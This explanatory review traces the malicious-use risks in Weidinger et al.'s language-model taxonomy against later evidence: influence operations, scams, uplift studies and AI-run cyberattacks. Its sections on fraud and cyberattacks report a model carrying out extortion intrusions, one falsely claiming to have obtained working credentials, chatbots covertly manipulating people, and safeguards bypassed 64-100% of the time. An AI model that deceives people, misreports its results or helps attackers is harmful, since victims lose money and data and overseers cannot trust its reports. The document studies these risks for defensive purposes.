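# Malicious uses in Weidinger et al.'s taxonomy of language model risks

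## The four malicious uses, as predicted in 2021 and revised in 2022

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorts the harms that language models may cause into six areas, one of which is "malicious uses". A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text which words are likely to follow others, and can therefore write text. The malicious uses area covers harm that people intentionally use a language model to cause. It has four entries: disinformation; fraud; code for cyberattacks and weapons; and surveillance and censorship.

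All 23 authors worked at or with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They began in autumn 2020, finished in summer 2021 and published that December, almost a year before ChatGPT brought language models to the general public. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) presented a shorter, revised version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They could not cite, in either version, a criminal or a government that had used a large language model for any of the four purposes, though evidence now exists for all four.

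### A taxonomy sorted by cause

Weidinger et al. wanted to help organisations that build language models make responsible decisions, to inform public debate, and to guide researchers working on remedies. In 2021 they described 21 risks in six areas. Besides malicious uses, the areas were discrimination and toxic language, information hazards (harm from true information), misinformation, harms from talking with human-like chatbots, and a group covering automation, unequal access and the environment.

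The risk areas differ in what causes the harm. A model repeats prejudice because its training text contains prejudice, and it states falsehoods because a likely sentence need not be true. In malicious uses, the cause is a person who deliberately uses the model to do harm. This is why two areas deal with false information. Weidinger and colleagues defined disinformation as false information that someone creates to mislead, and misinformation as false information without that intent. A chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine spreads misinformation. A user who has the same chatbot invent news stories to mislead readers is making disinformation, even if the model works as its designers intended. Better training data would help prevent the dosing error but do little to stop the user.

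To find the risks, Weidinger et al. held workshops and discussions among DeepMind researchers, then searched the literature for gaps, including work in computer science and philosophy, civil society reports and the news. They labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated". In the 2022 wording, an observed risk is one for which there is already evidence in language models, while an anticipated risk has not yet appeared but seems likely enough to merit attention. They expected anticipated risks to become observed over time. In 2021, malicious uses was the only area without an observed risk.

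An earlier forecast, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), set out what 26 authors expected after a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. They considered all kinds of AI, looked about five years ahead, and defined malicious use loosely, as any practice that aims to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They divided it into digital security (hacking and deception online), physical security (drones and other machines) and political security (surveillance, propaganda and faked media). They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out, against more targets. They also expected new kinds of attack, and expected attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

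Weidinger and colleagues did not cite this work in either version, but much of their reasoning is similar. Brundage and colleagues had argued, for instance, that automation would free attackers from having to choose between reaching many victims crudely and deceiving a few carefully. Weidinger and colleagues' prediction about fraud applies the same idea to text. Their taxonomy is narrower, because it leaves out attacks on AI systems themselves and mentions the physical domain only in a brief remark about autonomous weapons.

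### The four predictions

**Disinformation.** Weidinger and colleagues argued mainly that language models might make disinformation cheaper to produce than hiring people to write it. A model can draft hundreds of texts, and a person can then select or edit the useful ones. They also noted that some experts, in a workshop that Alex Tamkin and colleagues wrote up in 2021, thought hiring people would be cheaper.

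Weidinger et al. thought the biggest danger was arguably a false "majority opinion", created by synthetic comments that make a view seem widely held. Their example was the 2017 US consultation on net neutrality, when automated submissions swamped the Federal Communications Commission. They wrote that this risk had "already manifested". That is true of the tactic, but the submissions predate GPT-2 and GPT-3, the OpenAI models on which most of the taxonomy's evidence rests.

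Weidinger et al. cited demonstrations with GPT-3. A college student used it to write a blog post that reached first place on Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, and few readers noticed. Other researchers got it to imitate the writing of violent far-right communities. These tests show that a model can produce this kind of text, but Weidinger et al. could not tell whether the people behind disinformation campaigns had a financial or other incentive to prefer language models to simpler methods. They also found the effect of existing campaigns hard to assess. They thought that if propagandists did adopt models, disinformation might shift from a few static items that go viral to conversations fitted to each reader.

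**Fraud.** Sending scam emails in bulk cost almost nothing in 2021, and Weidinger and colleagues saw little room for a model to make it cheaper. They expected models to make scams more effective instead. A model could write a personal, plausible message to each of many targets and continue the conversation with those who replied. At the time, most scams sent the first message automatically, and a human took over once a target responded. A model that handled the early exchanges could identify gullible targets before a human spent any time on them, which would also make the scam cheaper.

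The prediction also covers impersonation. Someone could train a model further on a person's past messages until it wrote like that person, then use it to ask a relative or colleague for money. A fraudster or political campaign could also simulate a target, try out messages on the simulation, and send the one that drew the desired reaction. The same heading includes passing off a model's text as one's own in an exam.

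The evidence for the predicted scams was thin. Weidinger et al. cited a 2017 negotiation experiment, in which a small model planned its next message by simulating how the conversation might continue, and the withdrawal by Springer and IEEE in 2014 of 120 computer-generated research papers, which had been comparatively easy to detect. Neither case involved a scam of the predicted kind, and both predated large language models.

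**Code.** Code written by 2021 models needed human correction before it would run smoothly. Weidinger and colleagues expected later tools to produce simple working programs with less and less help, and thought people could misuse these tools to write malware or software that supports harmful technologies such as autonomous weapon systems.

Weidinger et al. relied on a warning about malware from the developers of a new coding assistant built on GPT-3. The developers suggested that such tools might lower the cost of polymorphic malware, which alters its own features to escape detection. Weidinger et al. also cited an experiment in which professional analysts believed false reports of cyber threats written by GPT-2. An attacker could use such reports to draw defenders away from real weaknesses. They discussed weapons in a single sentence and gave no evidence.

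**Surveillance and censorship.** The last prediction involves analysing text more than generating it. Governments that monitor what people write had needed very large numbers of human analysts, and AI was already taking over part of the work. A language model can learn to classify text from only a few labelled examples, so an official could give it some examples of political dissent and use it to find more, in far more text than people could read. Weidinger and colleagues expected this to cut the cost of identifying dissenters and of targeted censorship. They also feared a "chilling effect", in which people censor themselves because they expect to be watched.

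The technical evidence for this risk was stronger than for fraud. Large models already matched or beat human scores on SuperGLUE, a standard test of language understanding. Social networks used language models to find hate speech, and the models detected up to 95% of the hate speech the networks removed, though this figure doesn't measure how much went unnoticed. It is a small inference that such models could also find dissent, since the task is the same and only the examples change. A more accurate model would do more harm when used this way.

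### What changed in 2022

| Malicious use | Label in 2021 | Label in 2022 | Change in the heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Anticipated | Observed | None |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | Anticipated | Anticipated | "More targeted manipulation" becomes "targeted manipulation" |
| Code generation | Anticipated | Anticipated | "Cyber attacks, weapons, or malicious use" becomes "cyber security threats" |
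| Surveillance and censorship | Anticipated | Anticipated | None |

In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues changed the label for disinformation from "anticipated" to "observed", supporting it with three works they had already cited in 2021: the student's blog post, an experiment in which human raters could not tell synthetic articles from human-written fake news, and a 2021 study of how models could change disinformation. They did not explain the change, but the definitions suggest a reason. In 2021 a risk remained anticipated while further work was needed to show it in the real world. In 2022 a risk counted as observed if there was already evidence of it from language models, which a successful demonstration could provide. "Observed" therefore does not mean that anyone had caught an influence operation, a covert and organised attempt to sway opinion, using a large language model.

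The tone changed along with the label. The 2021 paper called it "possible" that models would produce disinformation more cheaply than people, and the 2022 paper called it "equally possible". The 2022 paper also dropped the passage that questioned propagandists' incentives. Because it covered anticipated risks in less detail, it cut the other three uses to a paragraph each and removed most of the reasoning about how fraud makes money.

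The 2022 version dropped weapons from both the heading and the text on code, again without explanation. The 2021 version had used the word to mean software. A reader might look for information on how to make other weapons under information hazards. Weidinger and colleagues took that term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who includes true information that enables someone to cause harm. Instructions for a chemical or biological weapon fit this definition well, but neither version mentions them. This gap is considerable, because a model's usefulness to someone who wants to build a weapon may depend far more on what it can explain than on the code it can write. The examples of what a model might reveal are private data, trade secrets, military strategy, and software security holes that programmers had discussed in its training text. The 2022 version adds that the coding assistant Copilot had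 leaked working API keys, which give one program access to another.

### Remedies and declared limits

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) only sketched remedies for malicious use, among them regulation, norms for responsible publication, and denying access to people who want to cause harm. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022) more definitely named limiting and monitoring model use as the main remedy for disinformation, and recommended controlled release and monitoring for malicious uses as a whole. These controls looked practical when only a few research groups and application developers could work with the models directly. They cannot be applied to an open-weight model once it is released, because anyone can download it and run it where its developer cannot monitor it.

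A second remedy was to detect synthetic text and flag it. Weidinger and colleagues reported that the best detector of text from a model called Grover was Grover itself. That helps a developer recognise the output of its own system, but it is less useful to a newspaper or platform that does not know which model wrote the text.

Both remedies are difficult to apply because Weidinger et al. defined malicious use by intent, which is hard to judge from the text of a prompt. In their example, either a satirist or a swindler might request an email in the voice of a famous journalist. The requests could be told apart only by what the user did with the email. To judge the request, a company would need to know more about the user, and Weidinger et al. warned that it might be unable to find out, or might invade the user's privacy by trying.

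The taxonomy covers only models that work with text, not those that combine language with images or other media. This restriction matters most for fraud, because imitating someone's voice on the telephone or face on a video call is a more direct way to impersonate them than imitating their writing style. The taxonomy also excludes risks that depend on capabilities several years in the future, and most risks that arise only in a particular application. Weidinger and colleagues stated these limits and called the result a snapshot and a starting point, which others would have to update.

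### Is the taxonomy too broad?

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) calls taxonomies of this kind invaluable for mapping possible harms but too broad for assessing a particular system. It defines risk as how likely a hazard is to become harmful and how bad the result would be. Both depend on the setting, which a list that applies equally to every language model cannot reflect. For example, a false statement matters a good deal when a user asks for political information but very little when the user wants a short story.

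Derczynski and colleagues proposed an alternative, the "RiskCard", which is a short document about a single risk. It records who could be harmed and how, what has to happen for the harm to occur, and sample prompts with the harmful output they produced. An assessor chooses the cards that fit the system. Each card also places its risk within existing taxonomies, and for this they used Weidinger's categories, including all four malicious uses. They proposed to build on the taxonomy rather than replace it.

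The stated aims of the 2021 paper answer much of the objection. Weidinger and colleagues offered an "initial taxonomy" to structure a discussion, and they called for new tools to measure the risks because developers did not typically analyse many of them. They did not assign probabilities or rank the risks by severity. The objection is stronger against the 2022 version, which they described as "comprehensive" and presented as a basis for evaluating models systematically. An organisation deciding whether to release a system needs to know how much a malicious user would gain from it, and the taxonomy provides no way to find out. RiskCards fit malicious use less well than other harms because they start from a known application, whereas a fraudster chooses the application.

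### Counting reported cases

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) collects 191 incidents from media reports, covering January 2023 to March 2024. The team found them with a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, and with a manual search. Its members came from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, and two of them, Iason Gabriel and William Isaac, had also worked on the taxonomy. The study includes systems that generate images, sound and video. It also defines misuse more broadly than malicious use, so it counts such things as undisclosed AI images in a candidate's own publicity.

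They separated tactics that exploit what a system can do, such as impersonation or the mass production of text, from attacks on the system itself, such as tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. Nearly nine in ten cases belonged to the first group. Almost all the attacks on systems were demonstrations by researchers, and only two took place in the real world. Most of the misuse required little technical skill.

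The team also recorded what people were trying to achieve. Because one case could involve several tactics, the shares below are out of 249 uses of a tactic for a goal, not the 191 cases.

| Goal | Uses of a tactic | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating opinion | 66 | 26.5% |
| Making money from content or services | 51 | 20.5% |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18.1% |
| Research demonstrations | 37 | 14.9% |
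| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% |
| Cyberattacks | 3 | 1.2% |

Disinformation and fraud, the first two predicted uses, have clearly occurred, but often in forms that the taxonomy had excluded. When Marchal and colleagues linked each tactic to a medium, text accounted for 78 of 258 links, or 30%. For impersonation, text accounted for only 3 of 56 links, while sound and video accounted for 49. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate several of an employee's co-workers on a video call, and the employee transferred $25 million to them. The taxonomy had included impersonation of a colleague, but in writing.

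Of the other two predicted uses, cyberattacks have three entries and surveillance has no category. Marchal and colleagues cautioned that the press favours sensational incidents and those that people can see or hear. Covert operations may go unreported, and companies may keep attacks on them private. A government that uses a language model to read its citizens' messages has even less reason to disclose it, so the missing category is very weak evidence that such surveillance was rare.

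## Disinformation and fraud since 2022

Weidinger and colleagues expected language models to make disinformation cheaper and fraud more effective. Marchal and colleagues' incident counts cannot be used to test either expectation, because they show that someone used a model but not how much money it saved or whom it persuaded. Later researchers measured cost and persuasion directly. They also asked how text reaches readers, which the taxonomy had barely discussed.

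### From texts to operations

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) studies whole influence operations, not just the text they use. The researchers, from OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University, drew on an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts. They used disinformation researcher Camille François's scheme, which separates the actors who run a campaign, their behaviour, and the content they spread. One of these can be genuine while another is fake, as when real activists use automated accounts.

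"Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations" (2023) predicted that language models would change who runs propaganda campaigns, how they run them, and what they publish. Cheaper text would attract more propagandists and help firms that sell propaganda. Operators could run bigger campaigns, test messages on more platforms, and use chatbots to talk to targets one at a time. The content would contain fewer foreign-sounding mistakes. It would also be harder to trace, because investigators often find networks of fake accounts by their repeated wording, and models can vary the wording of each message.

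Disinformation works only if it reaches people and changes what they believe. Goldstein and colleagues therefore divided an operation into four stages: someone builds a capable model, the propagandist gets access to it, the text reaches an audience, and the audience comes to believe it. In one experiment they described, researchers sent over 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails about as often as the students', or only slightly less often. But legislators expect mail from strangers, so the researchers could reach them far more easily than a propagandist with a new website could reach an audience.

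Goldstein and colleagues also expected language models to replace some of the human writers whose work could expose an influence operation. Russian military intelligence had once run a fake news site whose invented journalists plagiarised one another, until an editor noticed. Another Russian group later hired freelancers, who grew suspicious and looked into their employer. A model could write the articles without plagiarising, and the group would not need freelancers who might investigate it.

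### Is it cheaper?

Experts at a 2020 workshop disagreed about whether a model would cost less than hired writers. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, built a model of the choice. A person reviews the drafts and discards the unusable ones, and the operation saves money when

(w ÷ αL + c) ÷ p < w ÷ L

Here w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, so the right-hand side is the cost of writing one post by hand. On the left, α is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post, c is the computing cost of a draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. Computing costs so little that the condition is roughly α > 1/p. If reviewing is five times as fast as writing, using the model saves money once more than one draft in five is usable.

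Musser took wages and workloads from press reports about Russian propaganda offices, where workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour. At those rates, a post written by a person cost $0.44 on average. The speed of reviewing, α, was harder to estimate, so Musser tried values from 2 to 10. On average across 10,000 combinations of these figures, the model began to save money when about 25% of its drafts were usable. When 75% were usable, it cut the cost of writing by about two-thirds, saving more than $3 million on a campaign of 10 million posts.

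Suppose, for illustration, that paying a writer for a post costs $1.00, and that generating and reviewing a model's draft costs $0.17. If 10% of drafts are usable, each post takes an average of ten drafts and costs $1.70, so hiring a writer is cheaper. The model saves money once more than 17% of drafts are usable. At 50%, a post costs $0.34. Even if every draft is usable, the cost can't fall below $0.17, because someone still has to read each one.

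Some operators now review little of what their models produce. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in Bangladesh who used 29 accounts and a custom program to produce fake political news in batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. The person generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, intended for rural viewers with limited literacy. Musser had suggested that full automation might suit campaigns in which the quality of individual posts didn't matter, and this campaign seems close to that description.

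The cost model also applies to monitoring, the main remedy that Weidinger and colleagues proposed in 2022. Musser assumed that an operator who loses an account needs half an hour to two hours to replace it. Bans cost the operator very little if the company catches fewer than one output in 1,000, but they remove the incentive to use the model at all if it catches one in ten. An operator can also switch to an open-weight model. If both models produce usable text more than half the time and the open one does 90% as well, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts, compared with as much as $3.5 million when there is no alternative. In the example above, the operator would switch as soon as bans added about two cents to the cost of a draft.

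These estimates use 2023 prices, and models have become more reliable since, which favours the propagandist. The prediction therefore looks right about writing costs, but these are only part of the budget. Musser noted that maintaining a large stock of fake accounts often costs more than writing their posts.

### Is it more effective?

By 2023 there was some laboratory evidence that people found GPT-3's propaganda articles nearly as persuasive as articles from real covert campaigns. In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues looked for the effect in practice by studying a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI tools. After the change, the site published more, on a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment the later articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones. However, a before-and-after comparison of one site cannot rule out the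 influence of other changes in how its owners ran it.

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argued that fears about generative AI and elections were overstated. They reasoned that false content was already plentiful, and that people's attention and willingness to believe it limit its influence. Political persuasion is difficult, and voters have many other sources of information. On this view, a tenfold increase in propaganda might change very little, because most of it would go unread.

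Their argument about attention has held up better than their argument about persuasive ability. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people who persuade for a living or in competition. The AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because they are actions, whereas participants may change their answers on an opinion scale without giving anything up. Still, people in an experiment have agreed to take part, while a propagandist has to find people who will listen.

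Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to covert influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

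Covert operations may still work. An influence operation hides who is behind it, but its fake activists can argue openly. The chatbot in the long experiment had to hide its purpose and wait for the subject to arise. Anthropic found an example of such an operation in a network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group. The operators gave an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps, about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts so that it could copy his style. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. Weidinger and colleagues had predicted that this kind of imitation would be used for fraud. It is not known whether the agent changed anyone's mind.

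### How far operations spread

The Breakout Scale measures reach rather than persuasion. Ben Nimmo, later an investigator at OpenAI, published it through the Brookings Institution in 2020. It has six categories. The examples below date from 2026.

| Category | How far the content spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no real audience | Kenyan political posts, written in batches of 50 |
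| Two | Several platforms without reaching real communities, or one platform with some success | Commercial network of about 70 websites |
| Three | Several platforms, with signs of real audiences | Automated fake news in Bangladesh |
| Four | Media beyond the social platforms | Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Celebrities or public figures respond or repeat it | Russian front research centre in Latin America |
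| Six | A policy response, violence or other concrete action | None discussed here |

In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* covered five operations and gave them low ratings, none above Category Two. Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped with volume and translation but did not solve the main problem, distribution.

The commercial network in the table had the same problem in 2026. Its operators published at least 8,913 articles but found little real audience. The radio operation reached Category Four through a medium that doesn't require building up social media accounts. Anthropic found that people who used its model, Claude, to prepare material for the Russian state outlets Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT had a similar advantage, because they already had channels to publish through. One Telegram post matching this material drew only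 about 2,000 views, but other text went out on air.

The operation with the highest rating used AI the least for its propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, exposed a Russian operation that ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented manager. The centre's staff in Latin America apparently did not know whom they worked for. They produced most of its original material themselves, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, but also to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) noted in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of the false claims drew fact-checks and official denials.

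OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes an episode that fits the rating. The operators wrote that they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and a Polish news report followed. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

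The fake email spread far, but mostly not because of the model. The Breakout Scale rates the operation as a whole, and this one depended on impersonation, unwitting employees and an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians. The operators also hired real people even though they had a model, contrary to the expectation that models would let propagandists avoid that risk.

An Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report better supports the 2023 predictions. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished almost 100 of these articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University and worked on the Wack study, told NPR that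 a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years earlier. The model also helped with distribution, because good English persuaded editors to run the articles in outlets that already had readers.

### What threat reports can show

Much of this evidence comes from threat reports, in which an AI company describes misuse that it found and stopped on its own service. The company can see information that outsiders cannot, such as an operator's requests and, in the Russian case, what the operator told their boss. Investigators can then search for the same text online.

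A company sees only its own users, so it cannot detect operators who run open-weight models themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also described a growing number of people who used several companies' models for one purpose. Companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic called its own "the most notable and novel" rather than typical misuse. Nobody knows how many operations went unnoticed, so a rise in published cases could reflect more misuse, better detection or longer reports. Careless operators may also be over-represented. Linvill thinks the Russians' use of ChatGPT to save work helped to get them caught.

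The ratings also need to be read with care, because operators exaggerate. OpenAI found that the Russian group had claimed credit for events it did not cause. An earlier operation, "Stop News", received a Category Three rating partly because of its supposed partnerships with other organisations. In *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), OpenAI later acknowledged outside research suggesting that these were probably fictional. Follower counts can also mislead. OpenAI found one account with 17,000 followers that had posted for three days in 2014 and then not again until 2024, which is typical of a stolen account. A threat report is therefore good evidence that someone used a model in a particular way, but much weaker evidence of how common that use is.

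### Fraud

Researchers have since run experiments on both of the main predictions about scams, personalised messages and sustained conversation.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues (2024) tested personalised phishing emails on 101 people who had agreed to take part in a study. Spear phishing uses a message tailored to one person to get them to click a link or give up information. An AI system searched for public information about each target and used it to write the email.

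| Who wrote the email | Participants who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

The AI matched the experts without their labour, the combination of scale and personal attention that Brundage and colleagues forecast in 2018. With only about 25 people in each group, the difference between 54% and 56% is not meaningful, but the gap between personalised and generic emails is much too large to dismiss. Clicking a link is only the first step in a fraud, and many people who click would stop before losing money.

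Romance scams are a harder test because the scammer may spend weeks building trust before mentioning an investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had inside knowledge of such scams. The interviews suggested that 87% of the labour consisted of structured conversation that a model could take over, and that scam organisations already used models widely. The paper also reports an experiment in which participants chatted for a week without knowing which partner was a model. They trusted the model more than the human operators and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the humans.

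This supports the prediction about conversation and goes somewhat beyond it, since Weidinger and colleagues mainly expected models to handle the opening exchanges. A model that earns more trust than a person over a week could do most of the later work too. The experiment could not ethically take anyone's savings, so it did not test whether the model would keep its advantage when asking for a large sum.

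Criminals have adopted models for this kind of fraud. Anthropic reported that the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 included a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users. Three of the eight case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concern scams, one of them romance scams. These cases have no comparison group, so it is unclear how much more money the criminals made by using models.

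Official statistics have the same weakness. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from the American public, recorded about 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $900 million, roughly 4% of the $21 billion reported lost that year. The figure may be too low, because victims usually can't tell whether a model wrote a fluent email, and many never file a complaint. It may also overstate language models' contribution, because it can include cloned voices and fake videos, and it counts the whole loss even when the same scam would have worked with a human writer. Measuring that contribution would require comparing similar scams run with and without a model, as in the phishing trial, but with money lost as the outcome.

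## Cyberattacks and weapons since 2022

In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues asked whether a language model could help someone write harmful code. Models soon could, and researchers turned to the harder question of how much a model adds to what the person could have done without it. A model that repeats the first page of a web search adds very little, even if its answer looks alarming.

### Uplift and marginal risk

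Uplift is the difference between how well people do a task with a model and how well similar people do it with the other tools available to them. To measure it, researchers assign people at random to two groups and give the model to only one. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 15% succeed with it, the uplift is five percentage points, or 1.5-fold. A ratio can make a small change look large, since a threefold uplift may be a rise from 1 success in 1,000 attempts to 3.

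Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues applied similar reasoning to open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that critics should look at "marginal risk", the risk a model adds beyond that from closed models and older technology such as search engines. Under their framework, an assessor identifies the threat, establishes how serious it already is and what defences exist, and then looks for evidence that the model makes it worse. The assessor also considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states any assumptions. They found that published studies of misuse often skipped some of these steps. In phishing, for instance, a model may write a better email, but mail filters and browsers can still stop the malicious link.

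How much a model seems to help with weapons depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, in a small trial where novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Beam's developers concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the result was not statistically significant, one outlier affected it, and the trial was too small to rule out an effect. If each developer only has to match the last release, many small steps could add up to a large increase in risk that no single comparison would reveal.

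### Capability thresholds

AI companies have based rules for releasing models on uplift. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company commits in advance to stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and better protection against model theft. The main examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The companies revise these documents often, so the table uses the versions in force at the end of 2025.

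| Misuse | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Monitored, but no formal threshold | Thresholds for removing obstacles to large-scale attacks and for attacking well-defended systems without human help | Threshold for significant help with high-impact attacks |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Thresholds for helping people with basic technical training and for helping state programmes | Thresholds for helping novices make known weapons and for helping experts make new ones | Threshold for helping actors with low to medium resources cause mass harm |
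| Persuasion or manipulation | None | None since April 2025, when OpenAI dropped persuasion | Threshold for manipulation that could cause severe harm |

Two of the four malicious uses from 2021, fraud and surveillance, have no threshold of their own in any of the three documents. Disinformation has one only at Google DeepMind, and only where it involves manipulation on a severe scale. The companies still prohibit these uses in their terms of service, but thresholds are meant for catastrophes. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as severe only if it involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fraud consists of many smaller losses, and the harm from surveillance is hard to measure in deaths or dollars.

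The usefulness of a threshold also depends on how well developers can test for it. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the lower weapons threshold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists an uplift of 2.53-fold for Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for the smaller Sonnet 4. Anthropic had to make a judgement because neither number alone shows whether anyone could have built a weapon.

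### From coding assistant to operator

Cyberattacks were rare among the cases that Marchal and colleagues collected. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* gave the first detailed account of a model carrying out much of an attack. A criminal had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and had threatened to publish it. The criminal directed the campaign, while the agent broke into networks, helped decide which data to take, studied victims' finances to set the ransom and wrote the demands, some for more than $500,000.

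Three months later Anthropic described a larger operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). A group that the company believed was working for the Chinese state had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at four to six decision points in each campaign. The model made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained login details that did not work.

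That percentage measures how the work was divided, not uplift. A state can pay skilled hackers, so the group might have broken into the same organisations without a model, though more slowly and at greater cost. The uplift is likely to be larger for people who can't hire a team. By September 2026, Anthropic had found criminals and lone operators working in much the same way, some with attack software anyone could download.

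| Operator | Scale | Division of work | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state group | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | People refined the workflows; AI ran much of the operation | Theft of emails, drone technology and over 300,000 national identity records |
| Chinese-speaking group including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | People built the system and joined some intrusions; AI looked for software flaws day and night | More than a dozen possible new flaws in a month; theft of student data |
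| Suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters crime group | About 200 customers of one software company | AI agents did nearly all the work in the largest theft of login tokens | Tokens from over 40 organisations taken in about 34 hours |
| Lone French-speaking activist | 42 political parties, media outlets and other targets | One person managed a set of agents | Access to at least 14 targets; theft of about 140,000 records that included political opinions |

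Anthropic defines uplift in these cases as the extra harm done with AI, and looks at speed, scale and depth. Anthropic has no comparison group, so its claim that such campaigns would once have needed many skilled people is an expert judgement. The activist's case is the most persuasive, because it's hard to see how one person could have pursued 42 targets and built a searchable database of stolen personal data so quickly without help.

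Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen the same change. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy" in September, and in November the group described attackers moving from basic prompts to systems in which several agents work with little supervision.

More autonomy did not always mean more harm. Anthropic found that a person had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and decided how to make money from it. Most of the methods were familiar. AI mainly reduced the labour, which makes it worthwhile to attack organisations that were once too small.

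Weidinger and colleagues were right that models would need less and less help to write working code. Their worry about malware that changes to escape detection closely matches the Russian case, in which agents rewrote the group's malware whenever a security product recognised it. But they imagined a coding assistant that would write a program for a person to use. In the later cases, the model also ran the program and used the result to decide what to try next. Better code was therefore only part of the change, and much of the labour saved was work that had previously taken a team of hackers weeks.

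### How long can access be limited?

In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues recommended controlled release and monitoring. Anthropic tried a strict version of this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and build complete attacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within five months, the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could also build complete attacks. In Fasano and colleagues' tests, simple methods got past its safeguards 64–100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others have also measured how quickly open-weight models are catching up.

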